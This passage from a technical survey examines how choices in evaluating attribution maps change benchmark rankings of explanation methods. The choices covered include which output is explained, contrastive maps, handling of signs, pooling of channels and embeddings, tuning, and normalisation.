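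This result is strange if a network's logit gradients explain its decisions well, though it could also mean only that the unmodified network's gradients were noisier. Probability maps aren't fully reliable either, because a tiny, rapidly oscillating change to the loss can greatly change its gradient. But that change slightly alters the model's output, whereas a shift of the logits leaves every prediction unchanged.

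### How the last layer was trained

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, measured how shifting the class weights can change a benchmark score. They froze pretrained networks and trained only a final linear layer, or probe, to classify ImageNet photos. Adding the same vector to every class's weights gives a second probe with exactly the same predictions. In their example, the LRP maps for the class "bighorn" scored 65.7% on GridPG with one probe and 11.9% with the other. The choice between equivalent weights can therefore move LRP from well above to well below the 25% that an evenly spread map would score.

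They then compared two ways of training the probe. Cross-entropy compares the classes with each other through softmax. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, using the sigmoid function σ:

L = −Σ [t(c) log σ(z(c)) + (1 − t(c)) log(1 − σ(z(c)))]

With this loss, adding a positive amount to every logit increases the penalty for all the wrong classes, so the loss is not shift-invariant. The table gives GridPG scores in per cent. MoCo, BYOL and DINO train a network on images without labels, and CLIP trains it on images paired with text. B-cos networks are designed to yield attribution maps directly from their weights.

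| Network | Earlier training | Attribution method | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | LRP | 19 | 51 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | LRP | 50 | 80 |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | LRP | 48 | 66 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | LRP | 52 | 92 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | B-cos | 48 | 81 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | BYOL | B-cos | 43 | 71 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | DINO | B-cos | 43 | 80 |
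| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | with labels | Chefer and colleagues' method | 34 | 50 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | DINO | Chefer and colleagues' method | 31 | 43 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | MoCo v3 | Chefer and colleagues' method | 48 | 52 |

Changes in accuracy hardly explain these gains. The accuracy of the three ordinary transformers went from 73.2% to 72.8%, from 77.2% to 77.6%, and from 76.3% to 75.1%. Integrated Gradients and LIME also improved, but Gradient times input and Grad-CAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the change of loss can therefore add 40 points to LRP without reliably helping Grad-CAM, which is enough to reverse a ranking.

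The gains are much smaller on ordinary photos. Gairola and colleagues also measured the share of positive attribution inside the object's bounding box. For the transformer trained with labels, the score for Chefer and colleagues' method rose from 71.0% to 72.1%, compared with a rise from 34% to 50% on the grids. This makes sense if cross-entropy maps tend to highlight several objects at once, because that lowers the score a lot on a grid of four classes but very little on a photo with one object.

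Gairola and colleagues offer shift invariance only as a hypothesis for why binary cross-entropy helps, and the case for it is weaker than the bighorn example suggests. If ordinary training keeps the shared part of the weights small, removing it can't explain a jump from 52% to 92%. Subtracting the average class weights from a softmax cross-entropy probe, which changes no prediction, and scoring the maps again would test this directly. If the score stayed near 52%, the gain would have to come from something else, such as the two losses leading the probe to use different features.

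The attention rollout scores are also puzzling. Rollout doesn't use the probe, so its maps should be identical under both losses, yet its GridPG score rose by 4.8 points on the DINO transformer. Perhaps the two probes led to different images in the grids, or the code used a version of rollout that includes class gradients. If the images differed, that may also explain a few points of the other gains.

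### Contrasting one class with others

Researchers began contrasting classes explicitly because some logit maps barely changed with the class being explained. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) found that, for a picture with a zebra and an elephant, LRP gave almost the same map for both animals. The paper's contrastive version of LRP highlighted only the animal of the explained class.

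Write φ(c) for the logit map of class c, and C for the number of classes. Wang and Wang compare three contrasts:

- Mean contrast: φ(c) − (1/(C − 1)) Σ φ(s), averaging over all other classes s
- Max contrast: φ(c) − φ(s*), where s* is the other class with the highest logit
- Weighted contrast: φ(c) − Σ α(s) φ(s), where α(s) is the rescaled probability from above

For the plain gradient, gradient times input, and Grad-CAM without its ReLU, the weighted contrast is proportional to the map of the probability, so computing it takes one backward pass instead of one per class. For path methods, this proportionality holds at each step but not for the total, because the weights α change along the path.

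The contrasts can give conflicting results. The next table adds two pixels to the earlier example and keeps the probabilities at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Pixel | Gradients on the three logits | Logit | Mean contrast | Max contrast | Weighted contrast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
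| D | 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Mean contrast ranks C above D, but max contrast reverses the order. Max contrast ignores the third class, so it doesn't reflect that D is better evidence for that class than for the first. Mean contrast, in turn, can fail to add much to the logit. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found that the two gave almost the same Grad-CAM maps, because the maps of so many unrelated species largely cancelled out. The similarity also suggests that the part shared by all the logits was small in that network, as the argument about training predicts.

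Wang and Wang tested the weighted contrast on five datasets of lookalike classes: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They used only images where the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they kept the pixels with positive attribution, blurred the rest, and measured that class's share of the two classes' combined probability. They then repeated this with the pixels that had negative attribution.

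On the bird images, the runner-up's share started at 0.290. Keeping the positive pixels from the runner-up's Grad-CAM logit map raised it to 0.406, and keeping those from the weighted contrast raised it to 0.776. Keeping the negative pixels should lower the share. It fell to 0.137 with the weighted contrast but rose to 0.418 with the logit map, slightly more than with the positive pixels. The runner-up's logit map therefore did not help separate the two species.

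*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated the bird experiment with its own code. From a starting value of 0.288, the logit map reached 0.461 and the weighted contrast 0.759. The review also tested images where the runner-up had a probability below 0.1. On these, the top class started at a probability of 0.985, and keeping its positive pixels gave 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the contrast. The contrast still did somewhat better on the negative pixels, at 0.351 against 0.442. Most of the benefit therefore comes from images where the model gives substantial probability to more than one class, and a benchmark with few such images will show little of it.

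In another experiment, Wang and Wang used nine networks and nudged the pixels of 50,000 ImageNet photos in the direction each map indicated. Following the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy most. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the pattern after correcting an equation and learning that the published size of the nudge was wrong. They remark that the result is unsurprising, because a map of the probability should be better at changing the probability than a map of the logit. The same objection applies to the bird experiment, but the logit map failed too badly there for the result to be dismissed for that reason.

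### The number used for scoring

The objection applies to deletion tests in general, because these also track an output value. Suppose that deleting a pixel in a linear model lowers that pixel's value by 1, and that one method ranks pixel A first while another ranks pixel B first. Deleting A lowers the logit of the first class by 2 but leaves its probability unchanged. Deleting B lowers the logit by only 1 but lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.46. The first method therefore scores better if the evaluator tracks the logit, and the second if the evaluator tracks the probability.

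Srinivas and Fleuret recommend tracking the probability or the accuracy, since a logit can fall for reasons unrelated to the prediction. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues also score with probabilities, which they consider closer to the model's actual output. Scoring with probabilities is the better choice, but it favors methods that explain a probability. A fair comparison should either have every method explain the same output, or run each method on both the logit and the probability and report both scores.

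Overlap tests tend to favour logit maps. Wang and Wang conclude from their experiments that logit maps localise objects better, while probability maps concentrate on what separates the classes. A map for "husky" that marks only the eyes may correctly show what drove the decision and still get a low IoU against an outline of the whole dog. Mass accuracy would not penalise it, since the eyes lie inside the outline.

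Which output to explain therefore depends on the question. For "where is the evidence for a dog?", a logit is reasonable, provided the evaluator checks that subtracting the average of all the logits leaves the map much the same. For "why did the model decide on this class?", the log-odds are better. For "why this class and not that one?", which people ask about misclassified images and lookalike classes, a difference between two logits is suitable. The difference z(a) − z(b) equals log[p(a)/p(b)], so it depends only on the model's predictions, and its gradient isn't scaled down when the model is confident. The question has to name the second class because the answer depends on it. In an example from Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but is irrelevant to why the picture shows a dog and not a cat.

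### Choosing a token in a language model

A language model is also a classifier, and its classes are the tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution map tends to highlight "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". A map that contrasts "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", and one that contrasts it with "walking" highlights "stop".

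They adapted three methods. For erasure, which removes one input token i at a time, the contrastive score is

S(i) = [q(t | x) − q(t | x without i)] − [q(f | x) − q(f | x without i)]

where q is the model's output, t is the token to explain and f is the alternative, which they call the foil. On sentence pairs that test a rule of English grammar, such as "themselves" against "herself", the contrastive maps generally matched the word that decides the case better than the ordinary maps did. The ordinary maps did not always beat random scores. These pairs suit a contrast unusually well, since the two tokens differ in a single grammatical feature.

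The benefit to people was smaller. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Ordinary gradient times input raised this to 64.0%, and the contrastive version to 65.6%. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the corresponding figures were 48.3%, 49.8% and 52.3%, all close to chance.

Choosing tokens is harder for real mistakes, because a long answer can go wrong at many points. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the first token at which the output departs from a correct path. Four language models propose this token, and people check the cases where at least two agree. The alternative is the highest-ranked token that returns the output to a correct path when substituted, and its logit must be more than 1 below the wrong token's.

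Tan and colleagues found suitable pairs for only about 200 of 926 failures. The share was 40.7% on a mathematics benchmark, but 17.0% to 20.8% on benchmarks of coding, following instructions and acting as an agent. They conclude that the maps are informative for some failures but not for all, and even this applies only to failures where a single token made the difference.

Other researchers avoid choosing a token by explaining a whole stretch of text. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of all the output tokens and explains the total. *DeltaTrace* (2026) explains the score of a fixed span, which can be the entire response, including the model's written reasoning. The total includes every token, but its gradient weights them unequally, because the gradient of each log-probability contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is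 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. A gradient map of the total therefore mostly explains the least probable tokens, which may be wording in the reasoning rather than the answer. An evaluator who cares about the answer should explain its tokens separately.

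## Treating sign and colour channels

After fixing the class and the output value, the evaluator must decide how to handle negative scores and how to pool the colour channels. The right decision depends on what a negative score means for the attribution method.

### What a negative score means

A negative gradient means that the output would rise if the pixel's value fell. It doesn't show whether the pixel's current value is evidence for or against the class. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball, which has negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive gradients when it is white on a dark background.

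Integrated Gradients instead scores each pixel's contribution to the output. A negative score means that moving the pixel from its baseline value to its actual value lowered the output, so the sign depends on the baseline. For example, if a linear model gives a pixel a weight of 2 and the pixel's value is 0.3, the pixel scores +0.6 against a baseline of 0 and −0.4 against a baseline of 0.5. Gradient times input behaves as if the baseline were always zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, multiplying by the input can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

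A negative occlusion score means that the output rose when the patch was hidden. This is about as close as any method gets to showing evidence against the class. Negative LIME coefficients have a similar meaning.

Some methods produce no negative scores. Grad-CAM removes them with its ReLU. Variance-based methods perturb image regions at random and score each region by how much of the output's variance it accounts for, which can't be negative. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) proposes a signed version, which multiplies each region's score by the sign of f(x) − f(x without the region). The sign comes from occlusion and needs extra runs of the model, so the signed version is a new method rather than a way of post-processing the old one.

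### Four treatments of the sign

Keeping the signed value loses no information, but positive and negative scores can cancel when a test adds them up. Taking the absolute value keeps the size of each score but discards its sign. The positive part, max(0, φ), keeps the supporting evidence and treats opposing evidence as irrelevant. Squaring also discards the sign, and it exaggerates the differences between large and small scores.

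Four pixels are enough to reverse a ranking. Let pixels 1 and 2 be the true region, and let the two methods give these maps:

- Method A: (0.5, −0.9, 0.2, 0.1)
- Method B: (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.8)

Rank accuracy uses the two highest-scoring pixels. With signed values, A's top two are pixels 1 and 3, so A scores 0.5, while B's are pixels 1 and 2, so B scores 1.0. With absolute values, A's top two become pixels 2 and 1 and B's become pixels 4 and 1, so A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.5.

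| Treatment | Rank accuracy, A | Rank accuracy, B | Mass accuracy, A | Mass accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 | undefined |
| Positive part | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Absolute value | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Square | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The first row shows why mass accuracy needs non-negative maps. A's signed scores add up to −0.4 inside the region and −0.1 overall, which gives a share of 400%. B's scores add up to zero overall, so its share is undefined.

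The fair ranking depends on the kind of method. If A is the plain gradient, its −0.9 means the output is very sensitive to that object pixel, so the absolute value rightly counts in A's favour. If A is occlusion, the −0.9 means that hiding part of the object raised the score for its class, so taking the absolute value wrongly counts evidence against the class as support. If B is occlusion and pixel 4 shows a competing animal, taking absolute values also penalises B for correctly marking that pixel as evidence against the class.

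Deletion tests have the same problem. In an additive model, removing a feature lowers the output by exactly that feature's score, so the output falls fastest when features are removed in signed order, from highest score to lowest. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark of explanation methods, instead ranks features by absolute value, because both positive and negative contributions move a prediction towards its final value. It therefore measures the absolute difference from the original output.

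Removing features in order of absolute score works for the first feature but not always for later ones. With scores of 3, −4 and 1, absolute order removes the −4 first, which changes the output by 4. It then removes the 3, which leaves the output only 1 away from its original value. Signed order removes the 3 and then the 1, giving differences of 3 and then 4, so it looks better after the second step even on a measure designed for absolute values.

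Dropping the sign can also hide a disagreement between methods. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) uses the rank correlation of absolute scores to compare methods for explaining outliers. In one example, the map from its own method, LC, looks like LIME's map with the opposite sign, so the absolute rank correlation between them would be high. The paper therefore also reports the share of features whose signs match, but this share always equals 1 when the reference map is all zeros. Similarly, in randomisation tests, a map looks unchanged if only its sign flips and the evaluator takes absolute values.

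### Squaring and mass accuracy

Squaring a non-negative map leaves the order of its pixels unchanged, so rank accuracy stays the same, but mass accuracy can change a lot. For example, a map with a score of 3 on one pixel inside the region and 1 on each of three pixels outside it has a mass accuracy of 3/6 = 0.5. Squaring the map raises this to 9/12 = 0.75, and squaring it again raises it to 81/84 ≈ 0.96.

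A short derivation shows when squaring helps. Write S for the sum of the scores in an area and Q for the sum of their squares. The ratio of inside to outside mass is S(in)/S(out) before squaring and Q(in)/Q(out) afterwards, so

ratio after = ratio before × [Q(in)/S(in)] / [Q(out)/S(out)]

Q/S is an average of the scores that gives large scores more weight. Squaring therefore raises mass accuracy when this average is higher inside the region than outside, and lowers it when it is higher outside. A method gains from squaring if its few highest-scoring pixels lie on the object, even if it also assigns low scores across the whole background.

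Squaring can reverse a ranking. With pixels 1 and 2 as the region again, the map (2, 2, 3, 0, 0) scores higher than (3, 0, 1, 1, 1) before squaring, at 0.57 against 0.50, but lower afterwards, at 0.47 against 0.75. Neither map has a negative value, so the reversal is not caused by sign.

### From three channels to one

Pooling the colour channels involves the same choices, plus whether to let scores of opposite sign cancel across channels. The table shows the results of six common rules for two pixels. Pixel P has channel scores of 3, −3 and 0, and pixel Q has 1, 1 and 1.

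| Rule | What it computes | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | largest absolute value | 3 | 1 |
| Squared L2 norm | sum of the squares | 18 | 3 |
| L2 norm | square root of the sum of the squares | 4.24 | 1.73 |
| L1 norm | sum of the absolute values | 6 | 3 |
| Absolute sum | absolute value of the sum | 0 | 3 |
| Positive sum | the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative | 0 | 3 |

The four norms rank P above Q, while the two sums rank Q above P. For a gradient, each rule measures a different effect of small changes to the pixel. The plain sum gives the effect of raising all three channels together, which roughly means brightening the pixel. P's sum is zero because raising red and green together has no net effect, but shifting the pixel from green to red would change the output strongly. The L2 norm reflects this sensitivity because it gives the largest effect of any colour change of a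 fixed size. The maximum norm, which Simonyan and colleagues used to define the gradient map, gives the largest effect of changing a single channel.

Summing the channels is better justified for Integrated Gradients and other methods that divide up the output. Each channel's score is a contribution, so adding them gives the contribution of the whole pixel. The pixel scores then still add up to the change in output, which they no longer do if the channels are combined with a norm.

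A reasonable default is therefore to take the L2 norm of gradients across colour channels and the signed sum of contributions, then keep only the positive part of that sum if the test can't handle negative values. The order matters because adding channel scores of 3, −2 and 0 and then taking the positive part gives 1, while taking the positive part of each score before adding gives 3.

### How much pooling matters in CLEVR-XAI

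The most thorough data on pooling come from *CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022), the benchmark of computer-generated scenes whose filters were discussed earlier. It has 10,000 images, each with 3 to 10 objects that differ in shape, colour, size and material. It also has 39,761 simple questions about single objects and 100,000 complex questions that involve counting, comparison or spatial relations. A second rendering of each scene, with the lights off and a unique colour for every object, shows which pixels belong to which object.

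The background is the same grey everywhere, so it carries no information about the answer. The objects' shadows might carry some, but the masks leave them out. For complex questions it is less clear which objects are relevant, so the benchmark provides several masks, ranging from only the objects the question singles out to every object in the scene.

*Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Osman, Arras and Samek, 2020), an earlier and smaller study by the same researchers, tested three methods with the six pooling rules above. The researchers count ten methods in the full comparison, but the results list eleven. The full comparison uses ten pooling rules, because four of the six also have a version that first sets negative channel scores to zero. For each method and metric, it reports only the best-scoring rule.

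The maximum norm gave the best rank accuracy for every method that needed pooling. For mass accuracy, the best listed choices are all squared L2 norms, with negative scores removed first for Integrated Gradients and for Deconvnet, a relative of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM needs no pooling because its map has no colour channels.

The appendix to the full comparison names these winners but does not give the scores of the losing rules. The appendix to the smaller study does give them, for 15,935 questions about objects larger than average:

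| Rule | Mass: Gradient × input | Mass: Integrated Gradients | Mass: LRP | Rank: Gradient × input | Rank: Integrated Gradients | Rank: LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Squared L2 norm | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| L2 norm | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| L1 norm | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
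| Absolute sum | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Positive sum | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

For mass accuracy, only squaring makes much difference. The L2 norm and its square rank the pixels identically, but using the square raises the score by 0.25 for Integrated Gradients and 0.21 for LRP. These gains are larger than the gap between the two methods under any single rule, which is 0.07 to 0.12. If one paper scored Integrated Gradients with the squared norm and another scored LRP with any other rule, a reader comparing them would wrongly conclude that Integrated Gradients was more accurate.

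For rank accuracy, the positive sum is the outlier. Integrated Gradients scores 0.17 lower with it than with the absolute sum. LRP scores the same under the L1 norm, the absolute sum and the positive sum on both metrics, as one would expect from a map with no negative values.

The drop for Integrated Gradients probably comes from how rank accuracy is calculated. Integrated Gradients has about the same mass accuracy with and without the negative scores, so both signs seem to be concentrated on the target to a similar degree. But if many of the target's pixels have a negative total, there are too few positive ones to fill the top K places, and pixels from outside the target take some of them. Rank accuracy therefore penalises any signed method that assigns negative scores to pixels within the target. Mass accuracy computed on the positive part is safer for such methods.

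In this study, at least, pooling did not change the order of the methods when all three used the same rule. LRP came first, Integrated Gradients second and gradient times input third in all twelve comparisons. That result also depends on the baseline for Integrated Gradients, which was the average colour of the training images. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients did about as badly as gradient times input.

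### Choosing the best version with the answers in hand

Arras and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned each method on the same data they used for the ranking. In a footnote, they contrast this with the normal machine learning practice of tuning on one dataset and reporting results on another. They say they did this to compare the methods thoroughly, and add that an ideal method would have no settings to tune.

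Some methods had more room to improve than others. For SmoothGrad, the researchers considered four formulas, five noise levels, four sample sizes and ten pooling rules, which makes 800 possible combinations. The plain gradient had 20, and Grad-CAM had 3, one for each position in the last convolutional block.

The main problem is that nobody explaining an ordinary model has the masks, so nobody could find these settings in practice. The published scores are best cases, and a method that does well only when carefully tuned looks as good as one that does well immediately. Arras and colleagues attribute SmoothGrad's small advantage over the plain gradient to tuning. Luck is a smaller problem. SmoothGrad's scores for single questions have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the average over some 39,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.002, and even the luckiest of 800 combinations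 would gain only about 0.01.

The complex questions partly test whether tuning inflated the scores, because the researchers kept the settings they had chosen on the simple questions. With the narrowest mask, LRP's mass accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.85 on the simple questions. SmoothGrad fell from 0.60 to 0.49, while guided backpropagation rose from 0.58 to 0.65, overtaking SmoothGrad. The overall order of the methods stayed largely the same. These results are consistent with tuning having inflated SmoothGrad's score, but they don't prove it, because the masks also differ between the two sets of questions.

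Tuning also meant that some methods were squared more times than others. The plain gradient did best on mass accuracy when it was squared before the squared norm was applied, so it was scored on the fourth power of the gradient. Integrated Gradients and LRP had no option to square before the norm and were scored on squares. High powers concentrate a map in its few brightest pixels, which may help explain why the plain gradient overtook Integrated Gradients on large objects in mass accuracy but not in rank accuracy. Scoring every method on the same power would show how much of that change in ranking remains.

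### Squaring before and after averaging

In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues recommended taking the absolute value of gradients for photographs, based on visual inspection rather than a quantitative test. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* later supported their advice with evidence from planted triggers.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tested squaring on a large scale in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), replaces the highest-scoring pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trains a ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Removing the pixels that a good attribution map scores highest should leave the network little to learn from, so lower accuracy is better. They repeated the training five times for each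 condition.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on Food 101, a dataset of food photos, after the top 90% of pixels were removed. Accuracy was 84.5% on the original photos and 68.4% when the removed pixels were chosen at random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average.

| Underlying method | Single map | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
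|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 78.4 | 83.1 | 8.3 | 15.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9 | 82.9 | 27.8 | 25.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.7 | 69.2 | 25.0 | 23.9 |

All three single maps did worse than random removal, and ordinary SmoothGrad was no better than random. The squared and variance versions did far better than the single maps and ordinary SmoothGrad. The choice of version also changes which underlying method looks best, with guided backpropagation leading in the first two columns and the plain gradient in the last two.

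Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of the sign by squaring single maps without any averaging, which ranks pixels the same way as taking absolute values. Squaring helped every method, and guided backpropagation most, with a gain of 8.4 percentage points at 90% removal. Yet it brought the methods only slightly above random, so dropping the sign explains a small part of the improvement.

The rest comes from squaring *before* averaging. If g is the gradient of a pixel under different samples of noise, then

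average of g² = (average of g)² + variance of g

SmoothGrad-Squared equals the square of ordinary SmoothGrad plus VarGrad. Consider a pixel whose gradient is +3 for one noise sample and −3 for another, and a second pixel whose gradient is +1 both times. SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1, and squaring afterwards doesn't change that. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 9 and 1. VarGrad did about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared in most cases, so performance in ROAR seems to depend on how strongly a pixel's gradient fluctuates under noise, not on its average size or direction. Hooker and colleagues left open why this should be so useful.

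The large gain did not appear on CLEVR-XAI, where VarGrad was generally no better than SmoothGrad, and the best SmoothGrad version for rank accuracy used unsquared gradients. Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were among the best methods on CLEVR-XAI, although they failed to beat random removal in ROAR. Arras and colleagues suspect that retraining takes ROAR too far from the original model.

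Hooker and colleagues ranked the single maps by signed value, while CLEVR-XAI removed the signs when pooling. This difference can explain some of the conflict, but Hooker and colleagues' control experiment shows that it can't explain much. Another likely cause is the pattern of removal. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad remove whole objects, whereas the other methods remove scattered pixels. A retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, and it still reached 63.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a random 90% of the pixels removed, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Compact maps therefore have an advantage in ROAR that they don't have in an overlap test.

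### Pooling for text

Language models represent each token as an embedding, a vector of hundreds of numbers, and gradient methods return a score for each number. The evaluator has to pool far more values than for a colour image, and the individual dimensions have no meaning that could guide the choice of pooling rule. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) compares the L2 norm of the gradient, the sum of its components, and its dot product with the embedding, which is gradient times input summed over the dimensions. Its formula for the L2 norm leaves out the square root, which doesn't affect the order of the words but would change any score based on their shares of the total. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean with the L2 norm because earlier studies had used both.

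The rules can easily rank words differently. With four dimensions, a word with the gradient (2, −2, 1, −1) has a mean of 0 and an L2 norm of 3.2, while a word with the gradient (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a mean of 0.5 and a norm of 1. The second word therefore ranks higher by the mean but lower by the norm.

A good argument against the mean is that it depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, much as the map of a single logit depends on an arbitrary shift. If we rotate all the embeddings in their vector space and adjust the rest of the model to undo the rotation, every prediction stays the same. The L2 norm of the gradient and the dot product also stay the same, but the mean and the L1 norm generally change.

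Unlike the L2 norm, the dot product has a sign. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show a film review in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from the L2 norm of the gradient and the lowest from gradient times input and LIME. All three methods may still be marking the token as important, because a strongly negative contribution would come last in a signed ranking and could come first in a ranking by size.

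To find out which versions can be trusted, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in three text datasets. In the simplest case, a special token determines the label. In the harder cases, a token determines the label only if a second token is also present, or the order of two tokens determines it. They trained BERT and an LSTM on data that included such examples. These models classified at least 99.7% of the fully synthetic test examples correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50% right, so the planted tokens must have driven the predictions. A good attribution method should rank those tokens highest.

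They tested six versions of the plain gradient (the L1 norm, L2 norm or mean, each with the logit or the probability), two of gradient times input and eight of Integrated Gradients. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. They conclude that details such as the pooling rule and the output value can significantly affect performance. A result for "the gradient" on text therefore means little unless the evaluator states how they pooled the dimensions.

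Evaluators pool again when they average a feature's scores over many inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) averages the signed scores of 32,768 internal features of a language model over 2,000 examples to compare the direction of each feature's effect. A feature that scores +2 on half the examples and −2 on the other half averages zero, just like a feature that never matters. The paper therefore also reports sign consistency, the fraction of examples that share the majority sign. For that feature it would be 0.5, a sign that the average of zero may hide effects that cancel out.

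## Normalising and clipping the values

After pooling, each pixel has a single score, but different methods' scores can still be on very different scales. Evaluators often rescale the maps to display them in the same colours or apply the same threshold to all. Some tests give the same result with or without rescaling, but in others the choice of rescaling can change which method ranks first.

### The formulas

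Write φᵢ for the score of pixel i in a map of d pixels. The common choices are:

- Min-max normalisation: (φᵢ − min φ) / (max φ − min φ)
- Division by the maximum: φᵢ / max |φ|
- Division by the sum: φᵢ / Σ |φⱼ|
- Division by the root mean square: φᵢ / √((1/d) Σ φⱼ²)
- Clipping at a percentile: any score above, say, the 99th percentile becomes equal to that percentile

Each of the three divisions scales the whole map by a positive number, so zeros stay at zero and signs and ratios don't change. Min-max normalisation scales the map too, but also adds a constant unless the lowest score is 0. Clipping changes only the highest scores and makes them all equal.

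Koenen and Wright trace most disagreement between methods to the different effects they measure, and rescaling doesn't remove this cause. After division by the maximum, a score of 0.5 means half the highest sensitivity in a plain gradient map, but half the largest contribution in a gradient-times-input map.

### Which scores can change

| Score | Multiplying by a positive number | Adding a constant | Clipping the top |
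|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion tests | No | No | Only through ties |
| Pointing Game | No | No | Only through ties |
| Rank accuracy | No | No | Only through ties |
| Rank correlation, signed | No | No | Only through ties |
| Rank correlation, absolute values | No | Yes, if it comes before the absolute value | Yes, if it comes before the absolute value |
| Pearson correlation | No | No | Yes |
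| Mass accuracy and GridPG | No | Yes | Yes |
| IoU at a fixed threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes, if rescaling follows |
| Distance between two maps | Yes | Yes, if the two constants differ | Yes |
| Sum of scores against the change in output | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Deletion tests use only the order of the pixels within an image, so normalising the map first does not affect the result. Clipping can change the result because it creates ties. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, clipping at the 99th percentile leaves about 500 pixels tied for first place. The test removes these pixels first, in an order that depends on the sorting routine.

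IoU at a fixed threshold depends on the lowest and highest scores in the attribution map. After min-max normalisation, a threshold of t selects the pixels whose original score was above min + t(max − min), so the scores of these two pixels determine the cut-off for the whole image.

Sensitivity measures add a little noise to the input and record how much the attribution map changes. Multiplying a method's scores by 100 also multiplies the measured change by 100, so the method looks less stable even though its explanations are the same. Dividing the change by the norm of the original map corrects for this.

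### Moving the zero point

For the map (−1, 0, 1, 0), with pixel 3 as the true region, keeping only the positive part gives (0, 0, 1, 0) and a mass accuracy of 1.0. Min-max normalising the signed map instead gives (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and a mass accuracy of 0.5, because the two pixels that had zero attribution now hold half of the total. Taking the positive part afterwards doesn't change this, since no score is negative.

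More generally, let the region contain K of the d pixels, and write S(in) for the total score inside it and S for the total over the whole map. Adding a constant b to every pixel changes mass accuracy from S(in)/S to

(S(in) + K·b) / (S + d·b)

As b grows, mass accuracy approaches K/d, the value for an evenly spread map. In min-max normalisation, b is the size of the most negative score, so a single pixel determines how far the result moves towards chance. Suppose an object covers a tenth of a 224-by-224 image, and the scores add up to 900 inside it and 100 outside. If the lowest score is −0.1, normalisation lowers mass accuracy from 0.90 to 0.23.

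This can reverse a ranking. A second method with the map (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2) has a mass accuracy of 0.6 with or without min-max normalisation, because its lowest score is already 0. The first map has a higher mass accuracy (1.0) when the evaluator keeps the positive part, but a lower one (0.5) after min-max normalisation. Applying min-max to every map therefore tends to lower the mass accuracy of signed methods but not of Grad-CAM.

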